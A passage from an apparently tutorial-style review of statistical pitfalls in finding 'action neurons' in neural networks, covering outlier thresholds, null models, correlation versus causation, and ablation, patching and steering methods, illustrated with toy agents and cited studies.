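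Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, encountered this limit while looking for failing disk drives. Their data covered more than 600,000 drives in groups of 14, and a z-score compared each drive's workload with the rest of its group. The scores stopped abruptly at 3.474, which is 13/√14, the limit for a group of 14. The team that supplied the data had attributed the cutoff to physical constraints.

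The problem gets worse when a group contains several extreme values, an effect called masking. Chamness and Traylor show that if k equally extreme values stand out from n − k identical ones, each has a z-score of

√((n − 1)(n − k) / (nk))

If one of 20 weights is 10 and the rest are 0, the large weight has a z-score of 4.25. If two of the 20 are 10, each has a z-score of only 2.92, and both fall below a threshold of 3. For large groups, the formula implies that equal outliers cannot pass a threshold of 3 once they make up more than about a tenth of the group, or a threshold of 2 once they make up more than about a fifth. In a layer of 64 neurons, six equally strong "fire neurons" can pass a threshold of 3, but seven cannot. The procedure is therefore better at finding neurons for actions that depend on one or two large weights, and it can return none when an action depends on more.

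One remedy is a test described by NIST, the US standards agency, that removes the most extreme value, recomputes the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this up to a maximum number of times chosen in advance. In the example with two weights of 10, the first scores 2.92. After it is removed, the second scores 4.13 among the remaining 19, so the test identifies both. However, the user has to guess the maximum number of outliers. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) points out that the test is certain to miss any beyond that number. Its simulations also show heavy masking when many outliers are close to the boundary.

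Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a different score, built from medians:

modified z = 0.6745 × (weight − median) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 0.6745 puts the modified z-score on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normal. A few extreme values barely change a median, so they don't prevent one another from being detected. In a sample of ten numbers, with eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two at 8.2 and 8.3, the two large numbers have ordinary z-scores of 1.87 and 1.91 but modified z-scores of 25.9 and 26.3.

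Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a threshold of 3.5, which flags at least one value in between 5% and 10% of normal samples of size 40. They intend the rule for picking out values that deserve a closer look. The score can't be computed if more than half the weights are equal, as in the example of 18 zeros and two tens or a network where someone has set most weights to zero, because it divides by the MAD, which is then zero. The rule also works poorly when the weights have heavy tails. Among 1,152 Laplace-distributed weights, it would flag about 32, more than the ordinary z-score does at a threshold of 3, because the MAD doesn't reflect how far the tails extend.

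### Comparing the weights with a null model

Instead of assuming a distribution, an analyst can build one. A null model is a set of comparison networks or data that lack the property under study but keep as much else as possible. The analyst computes the same statistic on the real agent and on B null versions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the resulting p-value as

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

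Suppose a trained agent has 15 output weights beyond a z-score of 3 and none of 100 untrained copies has that many. The p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The analyst can conclude that training produced more extreme weights than random initialisation does. The test uses only weights, so it does not measure their effect on the agent's choices.

More comparisons also require more null draws. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tests sets of neurons for 16 concepts by ablating each set and comparing the damage with that from ablating 320 random sets of the same size. At the end of training, 8 of the 16 did more damage than every random set, and all 8 remained significant after a stepwise Bonferroni correction. The smallest possible p-value with 320 random sets is 1/321 (0.00312), just below the strictest limit of 0.05/16 (0.00313), so with 300 random sets none of the 16 could have passed.

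*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), which studies artificial networks that copy the wiring of brains, points out that a null model tests exactly the properties it randomises while the rest stay fixed. It gives the example of a comparison that rewires a network at random and also moves the strong weights to different connections. Either change could then cause a drop in performance, although researchers commonly attribute the drop to the wiring.

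Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training made a difference. A statistic passes this test easily if it is sensitive to anything that training changes, such as the overall size of the weights. Kundu gave Claude the weights of 10 untrained networks of various kinds, and it recognised all of them as untrained, in one case from the scale of the initial weights and the biases of exactly zero. But untrained networks can be hard to beat on other measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from the activity of BERT, and at every layer they did much better than guessing. Classifiers trained on the activity of 100 randomised copies of BERT also did well, and the results for the trained model did not differ significantly from theirs at any layer.

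Shuffling the 64 weights to "fire" among the neurons doesn't change their mean, standard deviation or number of z-score outliers. The shuffle can only test a statistic that depends on which neuron has which weight, such as whether large weights tend to belong to active neurons. Reordering whole neurons, with all their incoming and outgoing weights, tests nothing because the network still computes the same function.

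A shuffle can also be far too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts inside networks trained to solve equations about space and time. Every concept in the study easily beat a shuffle of its values across positions, because shuffling destroys smoothness and the networks compute smooth functions anyway. The study therefore compares its results with those from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds 95% of them. An equivalent test for a "fire neuron" would train the same kind of agent on a game where firing has no use and check whether it develops equally extreme weights to "fire".

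Training more agents on the same game with different random seeds can show whether the pattern is an accident of one training run. The order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so the analyst can't compare neuron 7 across agents, but can count how many agents have any weight to "fire" beyond 4. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) similarly uses differences between runs to judge whether fine-tuning changes a language model's internal activity. The change was more than 16 standard deviations from the differences between seeds. That result came from a version of the analysis that used random directions in place of learned features, so it confirmed that fine-tuning had an effect but not that learned features were needed to detect it.

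A selected set needs to be compared with random sets of the same size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) checks how often an explanation of a model's behaviour changes when the analyst makes different but defensible choices. When all sizes were pooled, explanations from real analyses changed in 73% of comparisons and those from random sets of connections in 68%, so the real ones looked less stable. But random sets of more than 1,000 connections touched every component of the model, so they could give only one answer. With size held fixed, the real explanations were more stable, changing in 27% of comparisons, while the random ones changed in 42%.

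### Choosing after seeing the results

A threshold on weights has one statistical advantage. If an analyst fixes the action, the reference group, the treatment of signs and the threshold before running the agent, the selection does not depend on the states later used to test it. The advantage disappears if the analyst uses the results to make any of those choices. An analyst who ablates one set of neurons for each of 18 actions and tests each set at the 5% level has a 60% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and no set has an effect. Trying thresholds of 2, 2.5 and 3 and reporting the best result raises that chance further.

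Selecting neurons by their measured effects makes those effects look larger than they are. Suppose that ablating any one of 64 neurons changes the action in 2% of states, and an analyst tests each neuron on 100 states. If the tests are independent, there is a 63% chance that the neuron with the highest measured rate will have a rate of 6% or more, at least three times its true rate. On new states, its expected rate is still 2%.

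*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of reasoning circular analysis, or double dipping, because it uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against a blanket ban on using data twice, citing the qualification that the practice invalidates a test when the test statistic depends on the selection rule even if there is no real effect. Choosing neurons by weight alone and then measuring flip rates usually avoids this problem, but choosing them by weight times activity, or by flip rate, and then measuring flip rates in the same states does not.

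The remedy is to set some states aside for testing. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) ranks neurons on one set of legal questions, suppresses the top ones on new questions, and compares the result with suppressing equally many random neurons. Selected components can pass such a test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranks a small language model's 144 attention heads (components that move information between words) by how much removing each one hurts a copying task. The ranking on new examples was almost the same (correlation 0.974). The five heads chosen on the first examples had a larger average effect on the new ones than nearly all of 1,000 random selections of heads, including selections from the same layers. The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was weaker.

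Neurons in any network differ in influence, so sorting them by an influence score will put some influential ones at the top, even if the network has no "fire neurons" in any interesting sense. Testing the ranking on held-out states does not solve this problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares several ways of choosing features in language models, then ablates the chosen features on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution, which estimates the effect of an ablation, had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or coefficient size. Attribution is designed to predict ablation effects, so this result shows that the score works. The features with large coefficients changed the model's activity least when ablated, apparently because they were rarely active on the new prompts, much like a neuron with a large output weight that is usually off.

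Random neurons are a weak baseline for testing an influence ranking or a score of a neuron's wiring. Most random neurons do little, though a few of the random sets in *Calibrated concept profiles* included important neurons, and ablating those sets did great damage. Controls that match the selected neurons in layer and activity provide a stricter test. Predicting something that the sorting did not use is even more informative. For example, if a neuron makes an agent fire at approaching enemies, ablating it should stop the agent from firing in new states with an enemy nearby but mostly leave its other choices unchanged.

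## What a correlation between a neuron and the chosen action shows

Selecting neurons by their output weights ignores how active they are, so a natural next step is to run the agent and check whether a supposed "fire neuron" is more active when the agent fires. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. An analyst can record a 1 for each step on which the agent fires and a 0 for every other step, then correlate this record with the neuron's activation.

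Requiring a strong correlation rules out some neurons that don't affect the action. For example, Neuron B in the five-neuron agent had a large weight but was never on, so its activity could not have correlated with anything. But a neuron's activity can correlate strongly with an action without affecting it.

### How a neuron can track an action without causing it

A neuron may correlate with an action because both depend on the state. Many agents use the same hidden layers to choose actions and to estimate future reward. For example, a neuron that responds to approaching enemies might have output weights only to the reward estimate. It would be active whenever the agent fires at an approaching enemy, but ablating it would not stop the agent from firing.

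Neuroscientists can reduce this problem by showing an animal the same stimulus many times. Biological neurons are noisy, so their activity and the animal's choice both vary from trial to trial, and differences in the stimulus can't explain a correlation between the two. This doesn't work for a standard policy network without memory, because the same observation always produces the same activations. If the agent samples its actions, its choice can still vary, but the neuron's activation can't, so the two can't be correlated. Any correlation between a neuron and an action in such an agent therefore comes entirely from differences between observations.

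A neuron can also duplicate one that matters, as neuron E did with neuron D.

Some agents have a memory or receive their previous action as an input. Actions often come in runs, so a neuron that only records the previous action will usually match the current one. If an agent has two equally common actions and repeats its previous action on 90% of steps, that neuron's correlation with the current action is 0.8. Looking only at the steps where the agent switches reveals the problem, because the neuron matches the old action on those steps. A similar problem arises in brains, where signals can travel back from wherever a decision forms to the neurons under study. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* points out that researchers often treat correlations as evidence of a causal contribution when the correlations may have arisen this way.

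The agent's policy also determines which states are recorded. Suppose an agent fires exactly when an enemy is in its line of fire, and it has learned to wait by the left wall because enemies often pass there. In 1,000 recorded steps, it spends 400 by the wall and fires on 300 of them, and it spends 600 elsewhere and fires on 60 of them. A neuron that is active only near the left wall then has a correlation of 0.66 with firing. If we placed the agent at random positions, with enemies equally likely to be in line everywhere, the correlation would fall to zero even though the network was unchanged.

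### How much of a correlation comes from other neurons

In the last hidden layer, the output weights determine exactly how a neuron's activity varies with the decision margin. With vᵢ for the difference between neuron i's weights to two actions, and c for the difference between the actions' biases, the earlier formula for the margin becomes

m = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. A neuron's covariance with a sum is the total of its covariances with the separate parts. A constant like c contributes nothing, and a fixed weight simply multiplies the covariance of its part. Therefore

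Cov(hᵢ, m) = v₁Cov(hᵢ, h₁) + v₂Cov(hᵢ, h₂) + … + vₙCov(hᵢ, hₙ)

Only one of these terms, vᵢ times the variance of hᵢ, contains the neuron's own weight. In a layer of 64 neurons, the other 63 terms come from neurons that happen to vary with this one.

Suppose a neuron has a variance of 1 and a weight difference of 0.5, and each of the other 63 neurons has a weight difference of 0.1 and a covariance of 0.3 with it. The neuron itself contributes 0.5 to its covariance with the margin, and the other neurons contribute 1.89, which is 79% of the total. If its own weight difference were −0.5, the total would still be positive, at 1.39, so the neuron would correlate with an action whose margin it lowers.

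If the neurons don't correlate with one another, only the neuron's own term remains. Its correlation with the margin is then its weight difference times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the margin. Ranking neurons by this correlation gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the weight-times-standard-deviation score. But neurons in one layer share their inputs, so they are rarely uncorrelated.

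Neuroscientists have studied the same relationship because they can measure correlations but not the weights that a brain gives its neurons. In *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, Haefner and colleagues (2013) derived how correlations with choice depend on the readout weights and on the variability that neurons share, and showed how to infer the weights from measurable quantities. In *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) point out that a neuron with no role in the readout can still correlate with the choice if it is correlated with a neuron that has one.

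They also describe a special case in which the readout combines the neurons as accurately as the noise allows. Each neuron's correlation with the animal's estimate then equals the animal's discrimination threshold divided by the neuron's, where a threshold is the smallest difference in a stimulus that the animal, or an observer of that one neuron, could reliably detect. If a monkey can tell apart directions that differ by at least 2 degrees, and an observer of the neuron alone could tell apart directions that differ by at least 10 degrees, the correlation is 0.2. The formula doesn't include the neuron's weight. So the better training makes an agent's readout, the more these correlations will reflect what each neuron detects, regardless of how the network uses it.

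Requiring both a large weight and a strong correlation would reject neuron E, whose weights are zero, but a neuron can meet both requirements without changing any choice. Suppose the five-neuron agent has a sixth neuron, F, with a weight of 6 to L and 0 to R and activations of 0, 0.04 and 0.1 in the three states. F has the largest weight to L in the layer. Its activation is always a hundredth of D's, so its correlation with choosing L is the same as D's, 0.80. But F adds 0, 0.24 and 0.6 to the margins, which become −3, 1.24 and 7.6, and setting it to zero flips none of the three choices. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so it can't show whether a neuron's activation varies enough to change a choice. In the last layer, calculating each neuron's contribution directly is better than using its correlation.

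### A neuron that matters without correlating

The opposite error is also possible. A neuron with a large output weight can have no correlation with the chosen action if its own term in the formula cancels the terms from other neurons.

Suppose an agent must fire when an enemy is in view and hold its fire otherwise. Neuron 1 has activation h₁ = signal + noise, and neuron 2 has activation h₂ = noise. The signal is 2 when an enemy is in view and 0 otherwise. The noise comes from the screen's brightness, which is irrelevant to the task, and is 6 on a bright screen and 0 on a dark one. The margin for firing is h₁ − h₂ − 1, which equals signal − 1 because the noise cancels.

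| State | h₁ | h₂ | Margin | Choice | Margin with h₂ fixed at its average, 3 | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy, bright | 8 | 6 | 1 | fire | 4 | fire |
| Enemy, dark | 2 | 0 | 1 | fire | −2 | hold |
| No enemy, bright | 6 | 6 | −1 | hold | 2 | fire |
| No enemy, dark | 0 | 0 | −1 | hold | −4 | hold |

If the four states are equally common, neuron 2 has a variance of 9 and a covariance of 9 with neuron 1. Its covariance with the margin is therefore 1 × 9 − 1 × 9 = 0. An analyst who searched by correlation would discard it, as would one who kept only large positive weights to "fire". But fixing neuron 2 at its average flips two of the four choices, because the agent fires whenever the screen is bright and ignores the enemy. Setting it to zero flips one, because the agent fires when the screen is bright and there is no enemy. Neuron 1, the only source of information about the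 enemy, has a correlation of just 0.32 with the margin because brightness accounts for most of its variation.

This example is adapted from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013). *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* addresses the practice of fitting a classifier to brain recordings and then taking its large weights to mark the brain areas involved in a task. In the original example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, which gives both sensors equally large weights. In another example from the paper, two sensors have correlations of 0.83 and 0.04 with the experimental condition. The best classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation of the combined signal to 0.92.

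Haufe and colleagues recommend replacing each sensor's weight with the covariance between that sensor and the classifier's output, the quantity in the formula above. This works well for finding where a signal is present, but it would explain an agent's choices badly, since it would assign neuron 2 an importance of zero. They analyse a classifier that researchers attached to a brain, and the brain doesn't use the classifier's weights, whereas a policy network uses its output weights to choose an action. A neuron that only cancels noise therefore still helps produce the choice.

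### Silencing areas of monkey cortex

Experiments on monkeys have directly tested whether neurons whose activity correlates more strongly with choice also have larger causal effects on it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from two areas of the cortex, the middle temporal area (MT) and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). MT neurons respond to visual motion, while the activity of LIP neurons builds up gradually, as one would expect if they were adding up evidence for a decision.

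They measured choice probability, which is the chance that a neuron is more active on a random trial that ends in one choice than on a random trial that ends in the other, for the same stimulus. A value of 0.5 means no relationship. Choice probability averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. They then used a drug to silence neurons in part of each area. Silencing part of MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%, while silencing part of LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change over 21 sessions.

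The drug worked in LIP. Electrodes confirmed that it had silenced the neurons, and the monkeys chose targets on the affected side less often in a separate task where they could look at either target. Katz and colleagues also checked whether other parts of the brain took over. They found no sign of recovery within or across sessions, and performance held up even when they placed both targets on the affected side, but they left open the possibility that other areas do the same work in parallel. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* reports that silencing parietal cortex does impair decisions before the brain compensates. It also cites an earlier experiment in which electrically stimulating LIP neurons produced a small bias towards the choice they represent. LIP may therefore contribute to these decisions, but choice probability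 was still a poor guide to which area the monkeys depended on more.

A similar mismatch appeared in monkeys judging the direction of their own movement. Neurons in area VIP predicted the monkeys' choices substantially better than neurons in area MSTd, but only silencing MSTd impaired performance. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues combined the correlations with the effects of silencing to infer how much weight the brain gives each area. The data were consistent with the brain giving VIP too much weight or too little, depending on how noise is shared between neurons. This ambiguity disappears in an agent's last layer, where anyone can read the weights and calculate every covariance.

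### Correlations in trained agents

Meyes and colleagues made the most direct attempt to apply these methods to agents. They treated a high correlation as a sign that a unit contributed to movement in one direction. They trained agents to swing a pole upright on a cart, swing up a pendulum, and balance a pole on a cart with no swing-up. Each policy network had ReLU layers of 400 and 300 units and produced a continuous control signal rather than choosing from a list of actions. In a sliding-window ablation, they set a block of neighbouring units to zero, ran an episode, then moved the block ten units along and repeated the test. The blocks covered between 5% and 90% of a layer.

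Removing a block of 20 of the 400 first-layer units usually left the return on the cart swing-up task close to normal, but removing either of two blocks made the agent fail. The remaining units' correlations with the control signal had a high average and a wide spread when units 100 to 119 were removed, but a low average and a narrow spread when units 270 to 289 were removed. High correlations went with better returns in the pendulum task but worse returns in the balancing task. These results give no consistent rule for inferring a unit's importance from its correlation.

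The design makes it hard to tell how an ablation affects the other units, because the correlations after the ablation come from the damaged agent's own episode. An agent that drops its pole and leaves it spinning meets states that a healthy agent rarely sees, and a unit's correlation over those states would differ even if the ablation had not affected that unit. Some of the change in the correlations therefore results from the failure. Running the intact and damaged networks on the same recorded states would separate this change from the ablation's effect on the units.

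The order of units is arbitrary, so each block is effectively a random group, and removing it shows only how robust the layer is. In the balancing task, removing 30% of the first layer made no difference, and in the swing-up tasks some ablations even raised the return.

Meyes and colleagues report one observation that doesn't depend on the ablations. In the intact agent, single units correlated only weakly with the control signal. But while the agent balanced the pole, the layer as a whole switched between two distinct activity patterns, one for each direction of movement. They conclude that the units contribute as a group.

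Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rely more heavily on correlation. They look for "RL skill neurons" in agents that control robot arms or play Atari games. On each step, they check whether a neuron's activation is above its average and whether the agent's progress towards its goal is above average. The neuron's accuracy is the share of steps on which both or neither are above average, and its score is the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger. They say the highest-scoring neurons encode skills that the task requires.

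One of the paper's examples is a neuron whose activation is higher when a robot arm has succeeded in opening a drawer. But opening the drawer changes what the agent observes, so the neuron may be responding to the open drawer, in which case success causes the activation rather than resulting from it. When the agent learns another task, the method protects the selected neurons by shrinking the updates to their incoming weights. A neuron with a score of 0.9 receives 2% of its normal update. Compared with existing methods, this protection, combined with replaying some experience from old tasks, helped agents keep old skills while learning new ones. The neurons may well be worth protecting, but slowing a neuron's training does not test whether its activation changes the agent's choice.

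### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Image classifiers offer a larger body of evidence, because researchers have often removed units one at a time and compared the damage with how closely each unit tracks a class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, give the usual measure, the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

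A unit with an average activation of 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews an experiment, published the same year, in which Morcos and colleagues ablated units in image classifiers. They found little relationship between a unit's selectivity and how much accuracy fell when it was ablated. Most units had little impact, and those that mattered were about as likely to respond to a confusing mixture of classes as to a single one.

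However, overall accuracy can hide an effect on individual classes. Zhou and colleagues, whose experiment both papers discuss, found that ablating a selective unit could make recognition worse for some classes and better for others, with the gains offsetting the losses. A unit's selectivity correlated only weakly (about 0.22 in magnitude) with the largest loss its ablation caused in any one class. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. The class that was harmed was not always the one the unit responded to most, which is a problem for naming units after classes.

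Redundancy could also hide the importance of selective units. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the weak results for single ablations but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed units cumulatively.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on small images from 200 classes by over 2%. In another classifier, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They checked that the penalty had not just moved the selectivity from individual units to combinations of units.

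The experiment shows that a classifier can work well without highly selective units, but the selective units in an ordinary classifier may still contribute to its output, because a network trained under the penalty learns a different solution. Similarly, one agent might play well without "fire neurons" while another depends on a few of them.

If activity alone is a weak guide, combining it with influence on the output should help. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, tested this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They estimated how much each channel, a group of units that applies the same filter across the image, contributes to the highest logit. They then grouped channels that tend to contribute together, found the group most closely associated with each class, and compared it with a group built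 from activations alone. Choosing channels by contribution destroyed the network's ability to recognize the target class with fewer removals. For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. As with the attribution scores described earlier, part of this advantage is built in, because the channels were chosen by their estimated effect on the output.

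### Two tests in language models

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared correlation with intervention for individual neurons. They gave five language models a short record containing a website's name and its internet address, and asked for one of the two. They first found attention heads that the models needed for this task, then ranked the "neurons" inside those heads. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a head's output, which differs slightly from a neuron in a policy network.

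Two ways of ranking the neurons put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. The first ranking uses information gain, which is calculated without intervening on the model. It sorts a neuron's activation into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for network information or poses an arithmetic question. The second ranking uses how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the neuron is set to zero.

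Kadir and colleagues also used the top neuron in the ablation ranking to detect network questions. The table gives the detector's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Top neurons in the two rankings | AUC on similar data | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
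| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neurons | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neurons | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neurons | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The new data contained address records from another source, with trivia questions as the negative examples. In Qwen3.5-9B, a neuron that separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on the original data mostly ranked them in the wrong order on the new data. The model was the same, so the change came entirely from the prompts, just as the left-wall neuron's correlation depended on where the agent stood. In Qwen3-8B, the neuron that ranked first in the ablation ranking was a poor indicator of the task.

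The rankings disagree less than one match in five implies. Kadir and colleagues compare only the top neuron in each ranking, from a single run per model, and two nearly tied neurons could easily swap places. Kadir and colleagues also suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal. The rankings also measure different things. A neuron that detects arithmetic would have a high information gain without helping to retrieve an address.

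Overlapping signals cause more trouble when researchers select neurons by the weights of a fitted classifier. An earlier paper had used this method to identify "hallucination neurons", neurons linked to false answers, in language models. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) retested the idea in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two models with 348,160 neurons each. They collected questions that a model answered correctly in either all of ten attempts or none, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using the neurons' activity. The training penalised the total size of the classifier's weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The two to nine neurons left with nonzero weights for each model and set of questions were the "hallucination neurons".

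The classifier predicted well, with an AUC of 0.974 on biomedical questions for the model Gemma 3 4B. But this kind of penalty tends to keep one neuron from a group of similar ones and drop the rest, more or less arbitrarily. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one dropped neuron. Refitting the classifier on resampled data gave sets of neurons with an average overlap between 0.45 and 0.69, where 1 would mean identical sets. With a different penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked among the top ones. A large weight in such a classifier is therefore poor evidence that a particular neuron matters, even without the problem of cancelling noise.

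Cavus and colleagues then silenced the selected neurons. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on general trivia in Gemma, and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in a medical version of the model. Both changes were statistically significant, and they conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers. Their figures support this only weakly. Silencing random neurons instead lowered trivia accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. On the biomedical questions, it raised accuracy to 50.4%, a change twice as large as the one from silencing the selected neurons. The significance test compared the silenced model with the intact one, but a claim about these particular neurons needs a test of the selected set against the random sets.

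## Ablation, patching and steering: how to test a neuron, and how the tests mislead

Researchers can change a neuron's activation in several ways without changing the agent's observation. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron because each replaces the activation with a different value.

### What replaces the activation

| Method | The activation becomes | An effect shows that | No effect shows that |
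|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The choice depends on the neuron's activity, perhaps only as a constant push | The other neurons produce the same choice without it |
| Mean ablation | Its average over recorded states | The choice depends on how this state's value differs from the average | That difference doesn't decide the choice, though a constant push still might |
| Resample ablation | Its value in another state, drawn at random | The choice depends on which of its usual values the neuron has | The neuron's usual variation doesn't decide the choice |
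| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage across the test states | No constant can fully replace the neuron's changing signal | A constant works about as well as the real signal |
| Activation patching | Its value in a chosen second state | The neuron carries a difference between the two states that affects the choice | It carries no such difference, or too small a one |
| Steering | A value the experimenter picks, or the old value plus some amount | A push of that size is enough to change the choice | A push of that size is not enough |

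In the five-neuron agent described earlier, setting neuron C to zero flipped one choice. Fixing C at its average flipped none, because C never varies, and resampling or patching it would flip none for the same reason. Zero ablation shows the effect of deleting C, but testing whether C detects something requires one of the other methods.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found neurons like C in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to pick the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. But giving the 12 neurons the activations they had on other questions also barely changed the margin. Their activations were nearly constant, with a magnitude of around 2.5 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between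 questions. The model's answer depended on these neurons, but they didn't represent a particular city such as Paris.

The replacement value can also distort the network's behavior. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes removing an activation's information about the input from inserting false information, which it calls spoofing. Suppose a neuron's activation rises as an enemy gets closer. Fixing it at its average removes the information about distance, but also makes later layers respond as if every enemy were at medium range. Optimal ablation reduces this problem by searching for the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest, on average, to the original ones.

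Li and Janson compared the methods on the early language model GPT-2-small, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage by design, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the damage from the other methods came from the replacement value rather than the lost information. The components were attention heads and whole layers, so the proportions could differ for single neurons.

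The ablation method that does the least damage varies between models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of Mistral 7B, a language model. Its accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Resampling reduced accuracy to between 17.9% and 27.0%, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Values from an agent's own play should be less disruptive. In an image model, the effects of zero and mean ablation were statistically indistinguishable.

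Patching is useful for testing a claim about a specific difference between two situations. The blackjack agent's neuron 28 is off at a total of 14, so copying that activation into a total of 20 is the same as the zero ablation proposed earlier.

Steering is a poor test of a neuron chosen for its large output weights, because those weights almost guarantee that steering will work. In the last hidden layer, each unit added to a neuron's activation moves the margin by that neuron's weight difference, so a large enough change to any neuron with a nonzero difference can flip any choice. In the first state of the five-neuron agent, R leads by 3. Changing neuron B's activation by just over 0.6 makes the agent pick L, because B has a weight difference of 5, while the same result takes a change of just over 3 in D. This makes B look five times as powerful, although B is off in all of the agent's states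 and D ranges from 0 to 10. A fairer test keeps each neuron within the range it covers in ordinary play, and in that test B has no effect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a neuron tests whether its activity is necessary for a choice. To test whether the activity of selected neurons is sufficient, we can ablate all the others and see whether the agent still makes the same choice. If D is the only neuron left on in the five-neuron agent, the margins are −6, −2 and 4. The choices in the first and third states stay the same, but the choice in the second also needs C. We can also copy a neuron's activation from a state where the agent takes the action into one where it doesn't. Copying D's activation from the third state into the first raises the margin from −3 to 7, so D's activation is enough to make the agent switch to L there.

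A set of neurons can be sufficient to change an output without being necessary for the change. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model's preference switched from the right answer to the intermediate one. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

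Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that switched the answer had four neurons in one model, and seven and eight in the other two. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer, so neither subset was necessary.

This happened more often when the original decision margin was small. Separate subsets that worked existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the results, but the pattern makes sense because it takes fewer neurons to overturn a small lead. Likewise, a neuron in an agent will look more important if it is tested mainly in close decisions than if it is tested in clear-cut ones, so a flip rate means little without the margins of the tested states.

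### Direct and total effects

An ordinary ablation measures a neuron's total effect, including any changes it causes in later layers. The direct effect is the change in the output that comes through the neuron's own connection to it, with every other component held at its original activation.

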